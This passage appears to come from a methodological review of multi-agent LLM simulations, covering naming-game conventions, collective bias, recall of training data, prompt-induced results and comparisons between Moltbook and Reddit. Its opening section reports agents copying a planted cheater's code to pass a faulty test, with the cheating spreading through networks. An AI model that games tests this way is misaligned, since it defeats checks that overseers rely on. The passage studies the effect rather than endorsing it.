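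The largest experiment linked agents into twelve networks of 256. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time.

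Vaid controlled the planted cheater, the shape of each network and whether honest agents posted warnings, so there is experimental evidence that the warnings held cheating to 12% instead of 30%. The paper describes balanced conditions, typically with the same problems and number of sessions in each, rather than random assignment, but for fresh sessions of one model balancing serves much the same purpose. The contrast between 44% and 2% lacks this experimental basis, because after the first round the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour. An agent that cheats early can pass the cheat to its neighbours and then cheat again. In the later round it counts as a cheater with cheating neighbours, even though it influenced them and not the reverse.

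Some agents may also have cheated without a cheater to copy. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with only 2 of the 314 agents that saw an empty file. On the second problem that the networks worked on, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, although the planted cheater was still in place. Comparing networks that differ only in whether they contain a planted cheater would show how much cheating one such agent adds. To find out whether the agents also had to respond to one another, Vaid would need to run solitary agents and show them the neighbours' code recorded from a network.

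## Agreement that comes from the model or the prompt

When agents run on the same model, the model prior alone can make them agree. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) let agents choose any letter of the alphabet. The agents overwhelmingly chose A before interacting, and groups that went on to interact also settled on A.

If each agent independently picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$, two agents agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. For 26 equally likely letters, that is about 4%. If every agent picks A 90% of the time, two agents agree at least 81% of the time without any contact.

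Asking single agents for their preference first, and studying only choices on which they have none, is a limited precaution. The rest of Ashery and colleagues' experiment shows why.

### The naming game

In the naming game, players try to use the same name as whoever they happen to meet. Researchers use it as a simple model of how conventions such as the handshake arise, and groups of people who play it also end up with shared names.

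Ashery and colleagues usually ran groups of 24 agents. At each step, a program picks two agents at random and gives each a list of permitted names, typically ten letters, in a freshly shuffled order. Each agent picks one name. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt includes a record of its last five interactions, with both players' choices and points. The prompt describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, and the agent answers what Player 1 should pick. The prompt does not mention that partners change or that there is a population, and the scoring does not reward agreement across the whole group.

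At first most pairs failed to match and several letters were about equally popular. Then all the agents settled on one letter. This happened by the fifteenth population round (a unit of time that grows with the size of the group) with three of the four models, and took longer with Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups with 26 names to choose from.

The researchers then cut the list to two letters, Q and M, to trace where the group's choice came from. The supplement to Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's 2024 preprint of the same paper contains the raw counts.

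| Model | Agents choosing M with an empty memory | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

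None of the percentages in the second column differs reliably from half, so by the usual test the agents had no preference. This makes the agreement easy to attribute to interaction. If 24 agents each chose Q or M alone and at random, the more popular letter would have an average share of about 58%, and all 24 would agree about once in eight million tries. The live groups reached 100%, so interaction raised the share of agents using the same name by about 42 percentage points.

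Llama 3 agents leaned very slightly towards Q when alone, but all forty of their groups settled on M. Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*. The bias is beyond doubt for the three Llama models. Claude's groups split 26 to 14, which is weaker evidence because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on the letters. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, they settled on F in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be luck.

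The last two columns come from a test of how firmly a group holds its convention. The researchers filled every agent's memory with one name, then added "committed" agents that always used the other. One committed agent among 48 was enough to move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, but moving it from M to Q took six. Llama 2 groups gave up M only when two thirds of the agents were committed to Q. Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

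### Why agents without a preference form groups with one

The preference for M comes from how agents respond to their past interactions. A Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeats a name that has just succeeded (99.4% of the time) and almost always switches after a failure (97.3%). This pattern is the same for Q and M, but a difference appears after two failures in a row. An agent that played M against Q, then switched to Q and met M, chooses M next with probability 0.848. An agent with the opposite history, Q against M and then M against Q, chooses Q next with probability 0.451. If the letters were interchangeable, these probabilities would be equal. By the third interaction, the overall chance of choosing M is 56.3%. M then appears in more of the successful matches, which agents repeat, and its lead grows until no agent uses Q.

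The usual test examines the agent with an empty memory, which is only one of the many states it can be in. Each remembered interaction can take four forms (two possible choices by each player), so an agent that chooses between two names and remembers up to five interactions has $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1024 = 1365$ possible states.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, put a model into every possible memory state and recorded in a table how likely it was to choose each word. They could then simulate whole groups from this table without running the model again, and the results closely matched those from groups of live agents. (The first author's surname appears as Ashery, Flint Ashery or Flint on different papers.)

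They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words, including some with social meaning. Groups sometimes strengthened the preference that single agents had, and sometimes developed one where single agents were neutral. Groups could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups of different models could start from nearly the same point and settle on opposite words. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

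The table contains everything the model contributes, but interaction also affects the outcome. Predicting that outcome requires simulating the meetings that determine each agent's history. A slight asymmetry in the model sets the direction of the collective bias, and interaction amplifies that asymmetry until the group is unanimous.

Group size also complicates attribution, because larger groups settle on the same word more consistently. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% in small groups to 72%, then 98%, and 100% in the largest. Flint and colleagues found the same tendency for every model and word pair they tried, although the size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Ten large groups that all pick the same word therefore look the same as ten collections of agents that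 favoured that word from the start. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by asking agents alone or by starting the groups from different positions, but not by repeating the run.

### Whether the models were reciting

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised a different doubt about the naming game. Data leakage means testing a model on something that was already in its training data. They argue that social scientists have published a great deal about such games and that this work is probably in the training data, that a model recognises the game from the prompt, and that it has learned what players do in such games and how they end. If all three premises hold, agents that seem to be developing a convention may only be reproducing what their training data says about conventions, and the record of their choices would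 look the same either way.

To support the second and third premises, they showed 14 models the rules ten times each and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge "globally". Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted the convergence correctly. GPT-4.1 did all three, although it never used the name "naming game".

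Barrie and Törnberg also objected that an agent's repeating a successful name is trivial, because the simulation's code has a rule that cuts the agent's stock of names to the last one that matched. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that this rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that the puzzle is how pairs that have settled on different names come to agree. The published probabilities also count against the objection. After a success with Q, Llama 3.1 still chose M 0.3% of the time, so the code did not force the choice, at least in that test.

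Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that the models had recognised a different game from the one they were playing. GPT-4.1 described two players who would "lock in" their first successful choice and keep it. The researchers also asked several models, five times each, whether they faced one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. If agents had behaved as GPT-4.1 predicted, different pairs would have locked in different names and the group would never have reached the agreement seen in the experiment.

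This is a good answer to the idea that agents know the outcome in advance and play towards it. It is a weaker answer to the more modest idea that training supplies only a rule of thumb, which is to repeat what worked and otherwise copy your partner. Llama 3.1 behaves much as if it followed this rule. An agent can follow it without knowing anything about the population, and random pairing can then lead the population to agree. In that case recall and interaction are compatible explanations, because the rule comes from training and the agreement comes from agents applying it to one another. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note something similar in people, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

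The collective bias is harder to explain as recall of published research. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game with equivalent options because no published research on conventions gives a reason to expect one option, such as M, to win over another, such as Q. The bias also differs between models. It still comes from training in a broader sense, as a quirk in how a model treats particular letters after particular histories. Ruling out recall therefore does not show that the outcome is independent of the model.

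The reply also cites the committed minorities. An agent that followed the textbook would keep the established name, so a minority should not be able to displace it. However, an agent that copies its partner after a failure would eventually follow a persistent minority, so the rule of thumb can explain these reversals. It explains less well the Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned a unanimous convention without any failure. Explaining those groups requires some further asymmetry between the letters, which recall of the literature does not account for.

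The problem is more serious in some games than in others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse. Typical human behaviour in this game is well known. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that in informal tests in early 2024, most models gave published research as the basis for their choices in it.

### Starting groups from different positions

A model usually has its own view on matters of opinion, unlike on arbitrary letters. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, proposes a way to check whether a group has averaged its members' opinions or reverted to the model's view. The researcher assigns each agent a starting opinion on some claim, between 0 and 100, lets the agents interact, and records the group's final average. The researcher does this for several groups with different starting averages, then regresses the final average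 on the initial one to get a slope.

Let $m_0$ be the initial average, $m^*$ the final average, and $p$ the opinion that the model gives when asked alone. In Yang's model, an agent's new opinion puts weight $\gamma$ on its neighbours, weight $\eta$ on $p$, and the remaining weight on its own starting opinion. If all agents have equal influence overall, the group average stops changing when

$$m^* = \gamma m^* + \eta p + (1-\gamma-\eta)\,m_0.$$

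Solving for $m^*$ gives

$$m^* = (1-\kappa)\,m_0 + \kappa p, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The slope is $1-\kappa$. The *bias* is how far the average moved, $m^* - m_0 = \kappa(p - m_0)$. When $\kappa$ is near zero, the group's average ends close to where it started, so the slope is close to one and the bias close to zero. When $\kappa$ is near one, the average ends close to $p$ wherever it started, so the slope is close to zero.

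Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a model's own opinion is 10 and $\gamma = 0.4$.

| Pull of the model's own opinion | Final average after starting at 20 | Final average after starting at 60 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ($\eta = 0.03$, so $\kappa = 0.05$) | 19.5 | 57.5 | 0.95 |
| Strong ($\eta = 0.54$, so $\kappa = 0.9$) | 11 | 15 | 0.1 |

Both kinds of group can reach consensus, and a researcher who watched only one group might not notice any difference. A group that started at 12 would end at 11.9 with the weak pull and 10.2 with the strong one.

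Yang ran the test on six claims with four models, five times each. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, no group average moved by more than about 1.5 points. On "the Earth is flat", Claude groups fell by 46.2 points, GPT-5.5 groups by 46.1, DeepSeek groups by 18.4 and Gemini groups by 0.2. Claude's slope was −0.07. The model's own rating of the claim was about 2 and the starting averages centred on 48, so a complete return to the model's opinion would be a fall of 46 points, almost exactly the fall observed. The pattern was similar for the claim that vaccines are harmful, where Claude groups fell by 28.3 points and GPT-5.5 groups by 26.6. Yang counts DeepSeek as averaging on vaccines, but its groups fell by 6.5 points with a margin of 1.8, so they were still pulled, though less than the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups.

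A scale that stops at zero could distort the flat-Earth result, because opinions near the bottom can only move up. Yang therefore repeated the test with facts whose answers lie inside the scale, such as the share of the Earth's surface that is water, about 71%. Some groups started at 15 and others at 90. Qwen groups ended at the same value whether they started low or high, with slopes of about zero for all three facts tested. GPT-5.5 and Claude did so for water on Earth and oxygen in air, but their slope for water in the human body was 0.72. Gemini's slopes were between 0.89 and 1.01, so its groups stayed close to where they started, even when that was far from the correct answer.

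These results complicate Chuang and colleagues' 2023 explanation that agents reach consensus because of an inherent bias towards accuracy. Yang argues that this explanation conflates two effects. Agents average their views on debatable claims but return to the model's own view on settled ones, and Yang argues that this second effect depends on the model.

A slope of one does not prove that agents influenced each other. If every agent ignored its neighbours and kept its starting opinion, the slope would still be one, with no bias, because the final average would equal the initial average. So researchers also have to check that opinions moved closer together. In another of Yang's experiments, six agents argued in free text. The average spread of opinions at the end was 3.0 points for Claude and 4.6 for GPT-5.5, but between 59 and 76 for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen. Those three stayed divided,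 so a steady average would not be evidence of social influence among their agents.

Movement towards a neighbour may not be specifically social either. Yang measured how far an agent's opinion shifts for each point of change in a neighbour's opinion, then replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number. DeepSeek moved 0.47 points for a neighbour and 0.50 for the number, while Claude moved 0.11 and 0.09. The agents seem to have treated the neighbour's opinion as another number. The response to one neighbour also didn't predict how groups would behave. DeepSeek moved most in pairs, but its groups stayed divided. A measure of how agents respond to a whole group arguing in text was a better predictor. Across sixteen models, its correlation with the final spread of opinions was −0.70. Most of the groups had only six to ten agents and each condition had few runs, so the large differences are more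 reliable than the exact figures.

Other studies also find that group behaviour is more complicated than averaging. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), disagreement shrank exponentially over the rounds, but pretraining biases that varied by topic strongly affected the group's final opinion. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that averaging predicted agents' next step reasonably well but got the group's final opinion wrong. Small errors in the same direction add up over many rounds, so a model of influence has to match both the individual steps and the final opinion.

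*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) separates the pull of the majority from the model's own lean by fitting a number for each. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the pull of the majority stayed level or rose slightly, while the model's lean tended to shrink. A small pilot group may therefore overstate how much the model's own lean matters in a large one.

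### How often the prompt supplies the result

A prompt can produce agreement even when the model has no view. The audit in *The PIMMUR Principles* looked for this in 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked them to work out what the experiment was about. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases.

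The rate varied widely by subject, from about 95% for bargaining games to 25% for open-ended agent societies, the kind most like Moltbook, although there were only ten of those. An earlier check with older models gave 50.8%, so newer models may recognise more, but that check covered only 39 papers. The question also made recognition easier, because it asked the models to consider whether the instructions replicated a social experiment and to name the phenomenon under study, which suggests that there is one.

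The auditors then asked the same six models whether the instructions steered agents towards the reported result, and the models flagged 50.6% of them. This figure is a rough estimate, because the models agreed only moderately with human judges on a sample of 33 simulations (average Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models often flagged personality descriptions that the human judges considered harmless. The audit's most quoted figure is that 91.1% of studies break at least one of its six principles. This is not the share of false results, because a study can break a principle simply by not comparing its agents with real human data.

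Better evidence comes from five experiments that the auditors reran, first as published and then with a new design.

| Experiment | What the new design changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news among 30 agents | Dropped an instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents believing the story at the end fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies among three agents | Agents learned who liked whom from conversation, and had personalities | "Balanced" outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
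| Telephone game along a chain of 15 agents | Dropped an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message drifted from the original faster (coefficient 0.011 per step) |
| Following the herd on 2,152 questions | Agents heard others' answers in conversation, not from a list | Agents switched answers less often (odds ratio 1.54 between designs) |
| Growth of a friendship network of 300 agents | Agents chatted with others first and could not see how many friends each had | Broad spread of friend counts in both designs (exponents 1.90 and 2.13) |

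The fake-news result is the easiest to interpret because only one instruction changed. The share of agents who believed the story was 23.3 percentage points higher with the instruction (95% interval 11.5 to 35.1), and the difference was still 16.1 points when the auditors reworded the prompts. Nearly a third of the agents believed the story without the instruction, so the instruction explains only part of the original result.

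The experiment on friends and enemies tests the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that people avoid tensions such as being friends with two people who are enemies of each other. The fall of 26.3 points is just as large, but the new design changed several things at once, as well as the measurement. The original asked each agent for a positive or negative opinion, while the new version had agents write freely and used a program to score the sentiment. When the auditors tried the changes separately, concealing the purpose of the experiment lowered the share of balanced outcomes by 26 points, adding personalities lowered it by 14, and having agents interact made almost no difference.

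In the telephone game, the auditors also ran a version that told agents to be as *inaccurate* as possible. They found no significant difference between this version and the neutral one, and took that as a sign that the original accuracy came from the instruction. But the estimated difference was 0.044, larger than the 0.011 difference they did consider significant, though less certain (p = 0.079). The results show that the instruction mattered, but not that neutral agents are as inaccurate as agents told to be inaccurate.

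The network experiment is an exception, because its original design broke three of the audit's principles but its main pattern survived when the auditors corrected them. In both designs, a few agents collected many friends while most had few. The exponents that describe this pattern differed by 0.23 (interval −0.37 to 0.84), well within the margin of error, though three hundred agents are too few to pin down the exact shape of the distribution. A faulty prompt is therefore a reason to rerun an experiment, but not enough to dismiss it. The auditors picked these five because each had a known flaw and complete public code, so the results are little guide to how many of the other 571 would hold up.

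### Controls for the prompt and the model

*Neutral and reversed instructions* are the simplest control. Moltbook's files include the instruction to "be the friend who shows up". To test whether agents are friendly to one another without being told to be, a researcher can run one version with that line, one without it, and one that instructs agents to keep to themselves. Comparing the first two shows what the line adds. The third shows how far an instruction can change the behaviour. This helps when the first two look alike, because if the reversed instruction also changes nothing, the agents may be ignoring that part of the prompt. Each version needs several rewordings, because any change of wording can shift a model's answers a little.

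*Arbitrary labels* remove preferences that come with familiar words. Ashery and colleagues generated random six-character strings and kept only pairs for which a single agent had almost no preference. Groups still developed a collective bias, as did a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Given the strings XtmT2C and hsa1P6, this model chose hsa1P6 50.6% of the time at first and 63.0% by the second interaction. Random labels can therefore rule out an initial preference for a word, but the model may still respond more strongly to one label than to the other when they appear in its history. Researchers have to measure that separately, by swapping the labels in otherwise identical histories.

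A *disguised task* keeps the structure of an experiment but changes its story. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that this works, because a model can recognise the structure under unfamiliar symbols, and they would prefer an entirely new game. A compromise is to leave the rules out of the prompt and show agents only the points they earn. The researcher could then reward agents in half the groups for choosing differently from each other. In those groups, agents that respond to their results would stop matching, while agents that reproduce a familiar coordination game would keep trying to match.

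*Mixed model families* remove the prior that identical agents share. Groups of Qwen agents settle on "her" and groups of GPT-4o agents on "his", so if a group with equal numbers of both came to agree, at least half of its members would have adopted a word that groups of their own model do not normally settle on. Both naming-game studies used only single-model groups. Mixing works only where the models differ, and models from different companies may not. Yang's Claude groups and GPT-5.5 groups, for example, moved almost equally far on the flat Earth. A mixed group's result also does not show how much interaction contributed in a group of identical agents, because the two are different populations.

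*Recognition checks*, in which researchers ask a model what experiment it is in, are easy to run and easy to over-interpret. A model that names the game may have inferred it from the prompt. The naming-game prompt includes the rule that players gain points for the same choice and lose points for different ones, and "coordination game" is little more than a description of that rule. Even if the model remembers the research, it may not use it when it plays. Flint Ashery and colleagues make this point and admit that it is difficult to test conclusively. A failed check also proves little, because a model can follow a pattern from its training data without being able to name it.

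The reasons agents write down while they act are somewhat better evidence. In the experiment on friends and enemies, agents in the original design often cited Heider's theory when they decided whom to like. In the new design, an agent with two friends who were enemies would typically remark on the tension and stay friends with both. A model's stated reasons can differ from the real causes of its choice, but here the behaviour changed along with the reasons.

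The most direct control would be a model whose training data cannot include the research. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data stops around 1930, decades before anyone published on the naming game. If agents running on that model also came to share a name, they could not be recalling that research. If they did not, the cause might be that the model is less capable, so the test would also need a model of similar size trained on recent text.

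## Groups made up only of humans

Controls on the model and the prompt compare agents with other agents, so they cannot show whether people would behave the same way. Testing that requires a human group on a similar site or in the same experiment. If people start joke religions on new forums about as often as agents do, the behaviour is not specific to agents. If only agents do it, something about the agents or their site must explain it.

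### What likeness and difference can show

Neither result shows whether the agents' interaction caused the pattern. Write $A_1$ and $A_0$ for the average outcome in agent groups with and without live peers, and $H_1$ and $H_0$ for the same in human groups. Someone who compares two live sites measures only $A_1 - H_1$, which splits into two parts:

$$A_1 - H_1 = (A_0 - H_0) + \big[(A_1 - A_0) - (H_1 - H_0)\big].$$

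The first part is how far the populations differ before anyone interacts. The second is the difference between their interaction effects.

Suppose that in groups of 24, each member chooses a slogan from a list of ten. The outcome is the share of members who pick their group's most popular slogan. The table gives two possible results for people, and all the figures are invented.

| | Alone, pooled into nominal groups | With live peers | Interaction effect |
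|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| People, case 1 | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| People, case 2 | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

In case 1 both live groups reached 75%, but people got there mainly by influencing one another, while most of the agents had the same favourite from the start. In case 2 interaction moved the people four times as far as it moved the agents, but the agents agreed more, so an observer might wrongly conclude that agents are more easily influenced.

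Language models also learned from human text, so they can resemble people without any peers.

Human populations can end up alike without contact. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) had people sort unfamiliar shapes, and large groups that never met arrived at similar categories.

### Five communities on Moltbook and Reddit

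Goyal and colleagues matched Moltbook with a human site, Reddit, more closely than most researchers have. They chose five communities with the same names on both sites: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading, and offmychest, where people confide what is troubling them. Their data cover 27 January to 9 February 2026 and contain 73,899 posts and comments by 5,042 agents and 189,838 by 81,083 Reddit users. The dates, community names and page layout are nearly the same, so they cannot explain much of any difference between the sites.

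Activity was far more uneven among the agents on Moltbook than among Reddit users, with Gini coefficients of 0.84 and 0.47 respectively. The average agent wrote about 15 posts and comments, while the average Reddit user wrote 2.3. The most active agent wrote 4,219, nearly twenty times the Reddit maximum of 216.

Part of the gap between the Gini coefficients is arithmetic. People and agents enter the data only by writing something, so everyone has at least one text. If the average is $\mu$ texts, the coefficient cannot exceed $1 - 1/\mu$, which is its value when a single author writes everything beyond those first texts. The maximum is therefore 0.57 for Reddit and 0.93 for Moltbook, and both coefficients are fairly close to it. The share of texts written by the most active 1% of authors is better evidence of a real difference. It was 13.5% on Reddit, where it could have been as high as 58%,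 and 47.7% on Moltbook.

The agents also moved between subjects much more, with 33.8% posting in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. An author with only one text can't appear in two communities, and about 63% of Reddit users wrote only one, compared with 42% of agents. Leaving those authors out raises the shares to roughly 58% of agents and 1.4% of Reddit users, so the gap remains. Goyal and colleagues also took a Reddit subsample with the same number of authors as Moltbook, drawn from Reddit's most active users, and only 2.35% of them posted in more than one of the communities.

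That subsample matches the number of authors but not the number of communities they could choose from. Suppose the members of two sites behave identically, and each joins five communities at random. About 7% of members will belong to at least two of any given five communities if the site has 50 in total, but fewer than one in 100,000 will if it has 5,000. This problem affects the comparison because the five communities studied were a much larger share of early Moltbook than of Reddit, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. The true gap in roaming is probably large, but comparing 33.8% with 0.5% overstates it by an unknown amount.

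In posts, the agents also used "I" and related words 72% less often than Reddit users, and words for negative emotions 64% less often. These gaps remained when the researchers limited how many texts each author could contribute. They cite earlier research that found a similar formal, unemotional style in text from language models generally, so the model prior is a likely source of the gaps.

The model prior may also explain where agents and people were most alike. Goyal and colleagues picked fifteen terms per community and measured how much the contexts of those terms differed between the two sites. The distance was 0.345 in offmychest but only 0.077 in consciousness. The researchers suggest that models were trained on a great deal of philosophy of mind and reproduce its vocabulary well. They did not test either explanation by collecting posts from a model prompted outside Moltbook.

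### Why the agents' communities looked alike

Goyal and colleagues trained a program to identify which of the five communities a text came from, based on its wording. It was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit. The lower accuracy on Moltbook does not by itself show that agents grow alike through contact, or that all AI text sounds the same.

The researchers then kept only authors who had posted in a single community. Accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook and hardly changed on Reddit, at 73.5%. The overlap between communities' most distinctive words fell on Moltbook from 0.340 to 0.194, below Reddit's 0.253.

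This is because an agent keeps its writing style across communities. If the same agent posts in philosophy and in trading, it uses similar phrases in both, and the two communities look more alike even if no agent has influenced another. Individual agents were easy to tell apart. Given ten texts from each of fifty authors, a program identified the author 80% of the time on Moltbook and 30% on Reddit.

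However, removing the agents that post in more than one community also changes the mix of agents. About 63% of those that remain wrote only once. Others may have been set up for a single purpose, such as discussing trades, and would sound distinctive on any site. Goyal and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest experiments that vary the overlap directly. One such experiment could run the same agents twice, once free to post anywhere and once confined to a single community each.

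### Two more pairs of sites

Reddit was about twenty years old when Goyal and colleagues compared it with a newly opened site. Di Ciocco and colleagues avoided this age difference by using Reddit data from 23 January to 26 July 2008, the first six months in which users could create communities. Their measure of how far a community's posts stray from its name averaged 0.552 on Moltbook and 0.461 on Reddit. They also grouped communities that shared many members. On Reddit, communities in the same group were much closer in subject than randomly grouped ones (a similarity of 0.61 against 0.34), but on Moltbook they were only slightly closer (0.43 against 0.35).

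Di Ciocco and colleagues found that agents concentrate their comments in fewer communities than Reddit users do. This may not contradict Goyal and colleagues' results, because the two measures differ. Moltbook's general community has about ten times the activity of the next largest. An agent that writes 95 comments there and one each in philosophy and trading is highly concentrated by Di Ciocco and colleagues' measure, which counts every comment, but active in several communities by Goyal and colleagues' measure. Shared authorship could also explain why Di Ciocco and colleagues found Moltbook's communities less distinct from one another, since they did not limit their comparison to authors active in only one community.

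Matching the age of the sites introduced other differences. Reddit was growing throughout those six months, while activity on Moltbook peaked in the second week and then declined. People also used Reddit in 2008 largely to share links, so a title often described a page elsewhere. The researchers measured subject matter from titles alone, and these Reddit titles may not be comparable with the titles agents give their own essays.

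Chirper.ai is an older site for AI agents, similar to X. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 65,856 of its agents with users of Mastodon, a network of independently run servers where most accounts belong to people. On average, 42% of an agent's posts disclosed something personal, such as a job or a location, compared with 23% of a person's. Chirper's agents play characters that their creators describe in a prompt, and the study found that what agents disclosed was related to those descriptions. The prompts therefore explain at least part of the difference between agents and people here, and probably part of the difference between Chirper's agents and those on Moltbook, who write impersonally.

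Chirper's follower network also differed from Mastodon's. About 76% of Chirper's agents belonged to one large set in which any account could reach any other through a chain of follows, compared with 26% of accounts on Mastodon. Yet two accounts linked to the same third account were less likely to be linked to each other on Chirper (a clustering coefficient of 0.095, against 0.149 on Mastodon). Agents also often mentioned other accounts, but many of these mentions were not social ties. Of 232,858 mentions of accounts outside the data, 99.8% named an account that did not exist.

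The way the researchers collected accounts may have produced some of the connectedness. They started from 41,689 agents that Chirper recommended and found the rest through follows and comments, so every account they added had a link to another. For Mastodon, they collected people who had posted on one server, whether or not they had any links. Chirper also prompts its agents to connect, whereas Mastodon's users receive no such prompts. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), Chirper's system prompt instructs agents to treat the site as a social environment and build relationships. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports that the software repeatedly prompts each agent to choose from a list of actions that includes following another agent.

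| Comparison | What it matched | What it left unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Dates, community names, page layout | Age and size of the site, reasons for posting |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | Time since users could create communities | Decade, topics, growth, type of post |
| Zhu and colleagues | General type of site | Dates, topics, languages, method of finding accounts |

In all three comparisons, agents were very active but sorted themselves into distinct groups less clearly than people did, at least before Goyal and colleagues removed the agents that roam. The populations also differed in other ways. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) notes that Mastodon's early users included many academics and open-source enthusiasts. People choose when to post, while software activates the agents on a schedule, and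 humans directed an unknown share of the agents' posts. None of the three comparisons included people or agents without peers, so they measured only $A_1 - H_1$.

### The naming game with people

Experiments can remove many of these mismatches by giving both populations the same task. Researchers simulated the naming game on computers before they tried it with people. In *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) showed pairs of people a picture of a face and asked each person to name it. Players earned money if they gave the same name and lost money if they didn't (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *the name game*, 2015). They had no information about the whole group and no reward for group-wide agreement, but shared names still emerged. Whether one name took over the whole group depended on who played with whom.

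The agreement that Ashery and colleagues saw among agents is therefore not unique to AI, but people and agents may reach it in different ways. People invented names, whereas the agents chose from a short list, and agents that share a model may favour the same name on that list.

In the follow-up experiment, a group first settled on a name, and then confederates of the researchers kept entering a different one until the game ended (Centola et al., 2018, *Tipping Point Supplementary Materials*). The group switched once the confederates made up between 21% and 25% of it. Ashery and colleagues' agents had no comparable threshold, since the share of committed agents needed to switch the group ranged from zero to two thirds, depending on the model and the letter.

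### The same dilemma for people and agents

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with agents, using the same payoffs and networks. In each round, every player chose to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, and two defectors earned nothing. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator earned nothing. The agents' prompts called the choices green and brown to make the game harder to recognise.

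One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In the "networked" condition, players kept the same neighbours. In the "control" condition, the software reshuffled the links every round. The table shows how often players cooperated.

| Network | Players | Networked | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | People | 36.8% | 29.2% | +7.6 points |
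| Grid | Agents | 29.1% | 23.8% | +5.3 points |
| Uneven | People | 40.5% | 32.2% | +8.3 points |
| Uneven | Agents | 31.4% | 36.1% | −4.7 points |

The last column is more informative than the levels, because any general difference in cooperativeness between agents and people cancels out of it. People cooperated more when their neighbours stayed the same on both networks, but agents did so only on the grid. On the uneven network agents cooperated less, though this could be chance, since their figures come from one run in each condition. The control players also had live peers, so the difference measures the effect of keeping the same neighbours, not the effect of having any.

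Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models on the grid and continued with the one whose average was closest to the human result, a version of Llama 4, so its similar level of cooperation is partly due to that choice. Other features, which they did not select for, matched less well. On the grid with fixed neighbours, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 points among people and 7 among agents. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the researchers also simulated players who all cooperated at random with the same probability. These players' spread of cooperation was closer to the human spread than the agents' was.

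The agents also reacted differently to their neighbours. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so, whereas agents on the grid that had just defected were less likely to. Similar averages can therefore come from different behaviour, so a researcher studying how agents influence one another has to compare their responses to neighbours as well as the averages.

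### Published human results as a yardstick

Running a new human experiment for every model would be expensive. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) instead compares twelve open-weight models with published human results in five types of game, across 9,115 runs.

The agents behaved most like people at the start. In one game, four players each decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People typically begin by contributing about half and end near 15%. Of the eleven models with enough data, eight began within ten percentage points of the human starting level, but none ended within ten points of the human final level. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the beginning. Comparing only the first round would show a similarity that has little to do with interaction, because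 the players had not yet seen what anyone else did.

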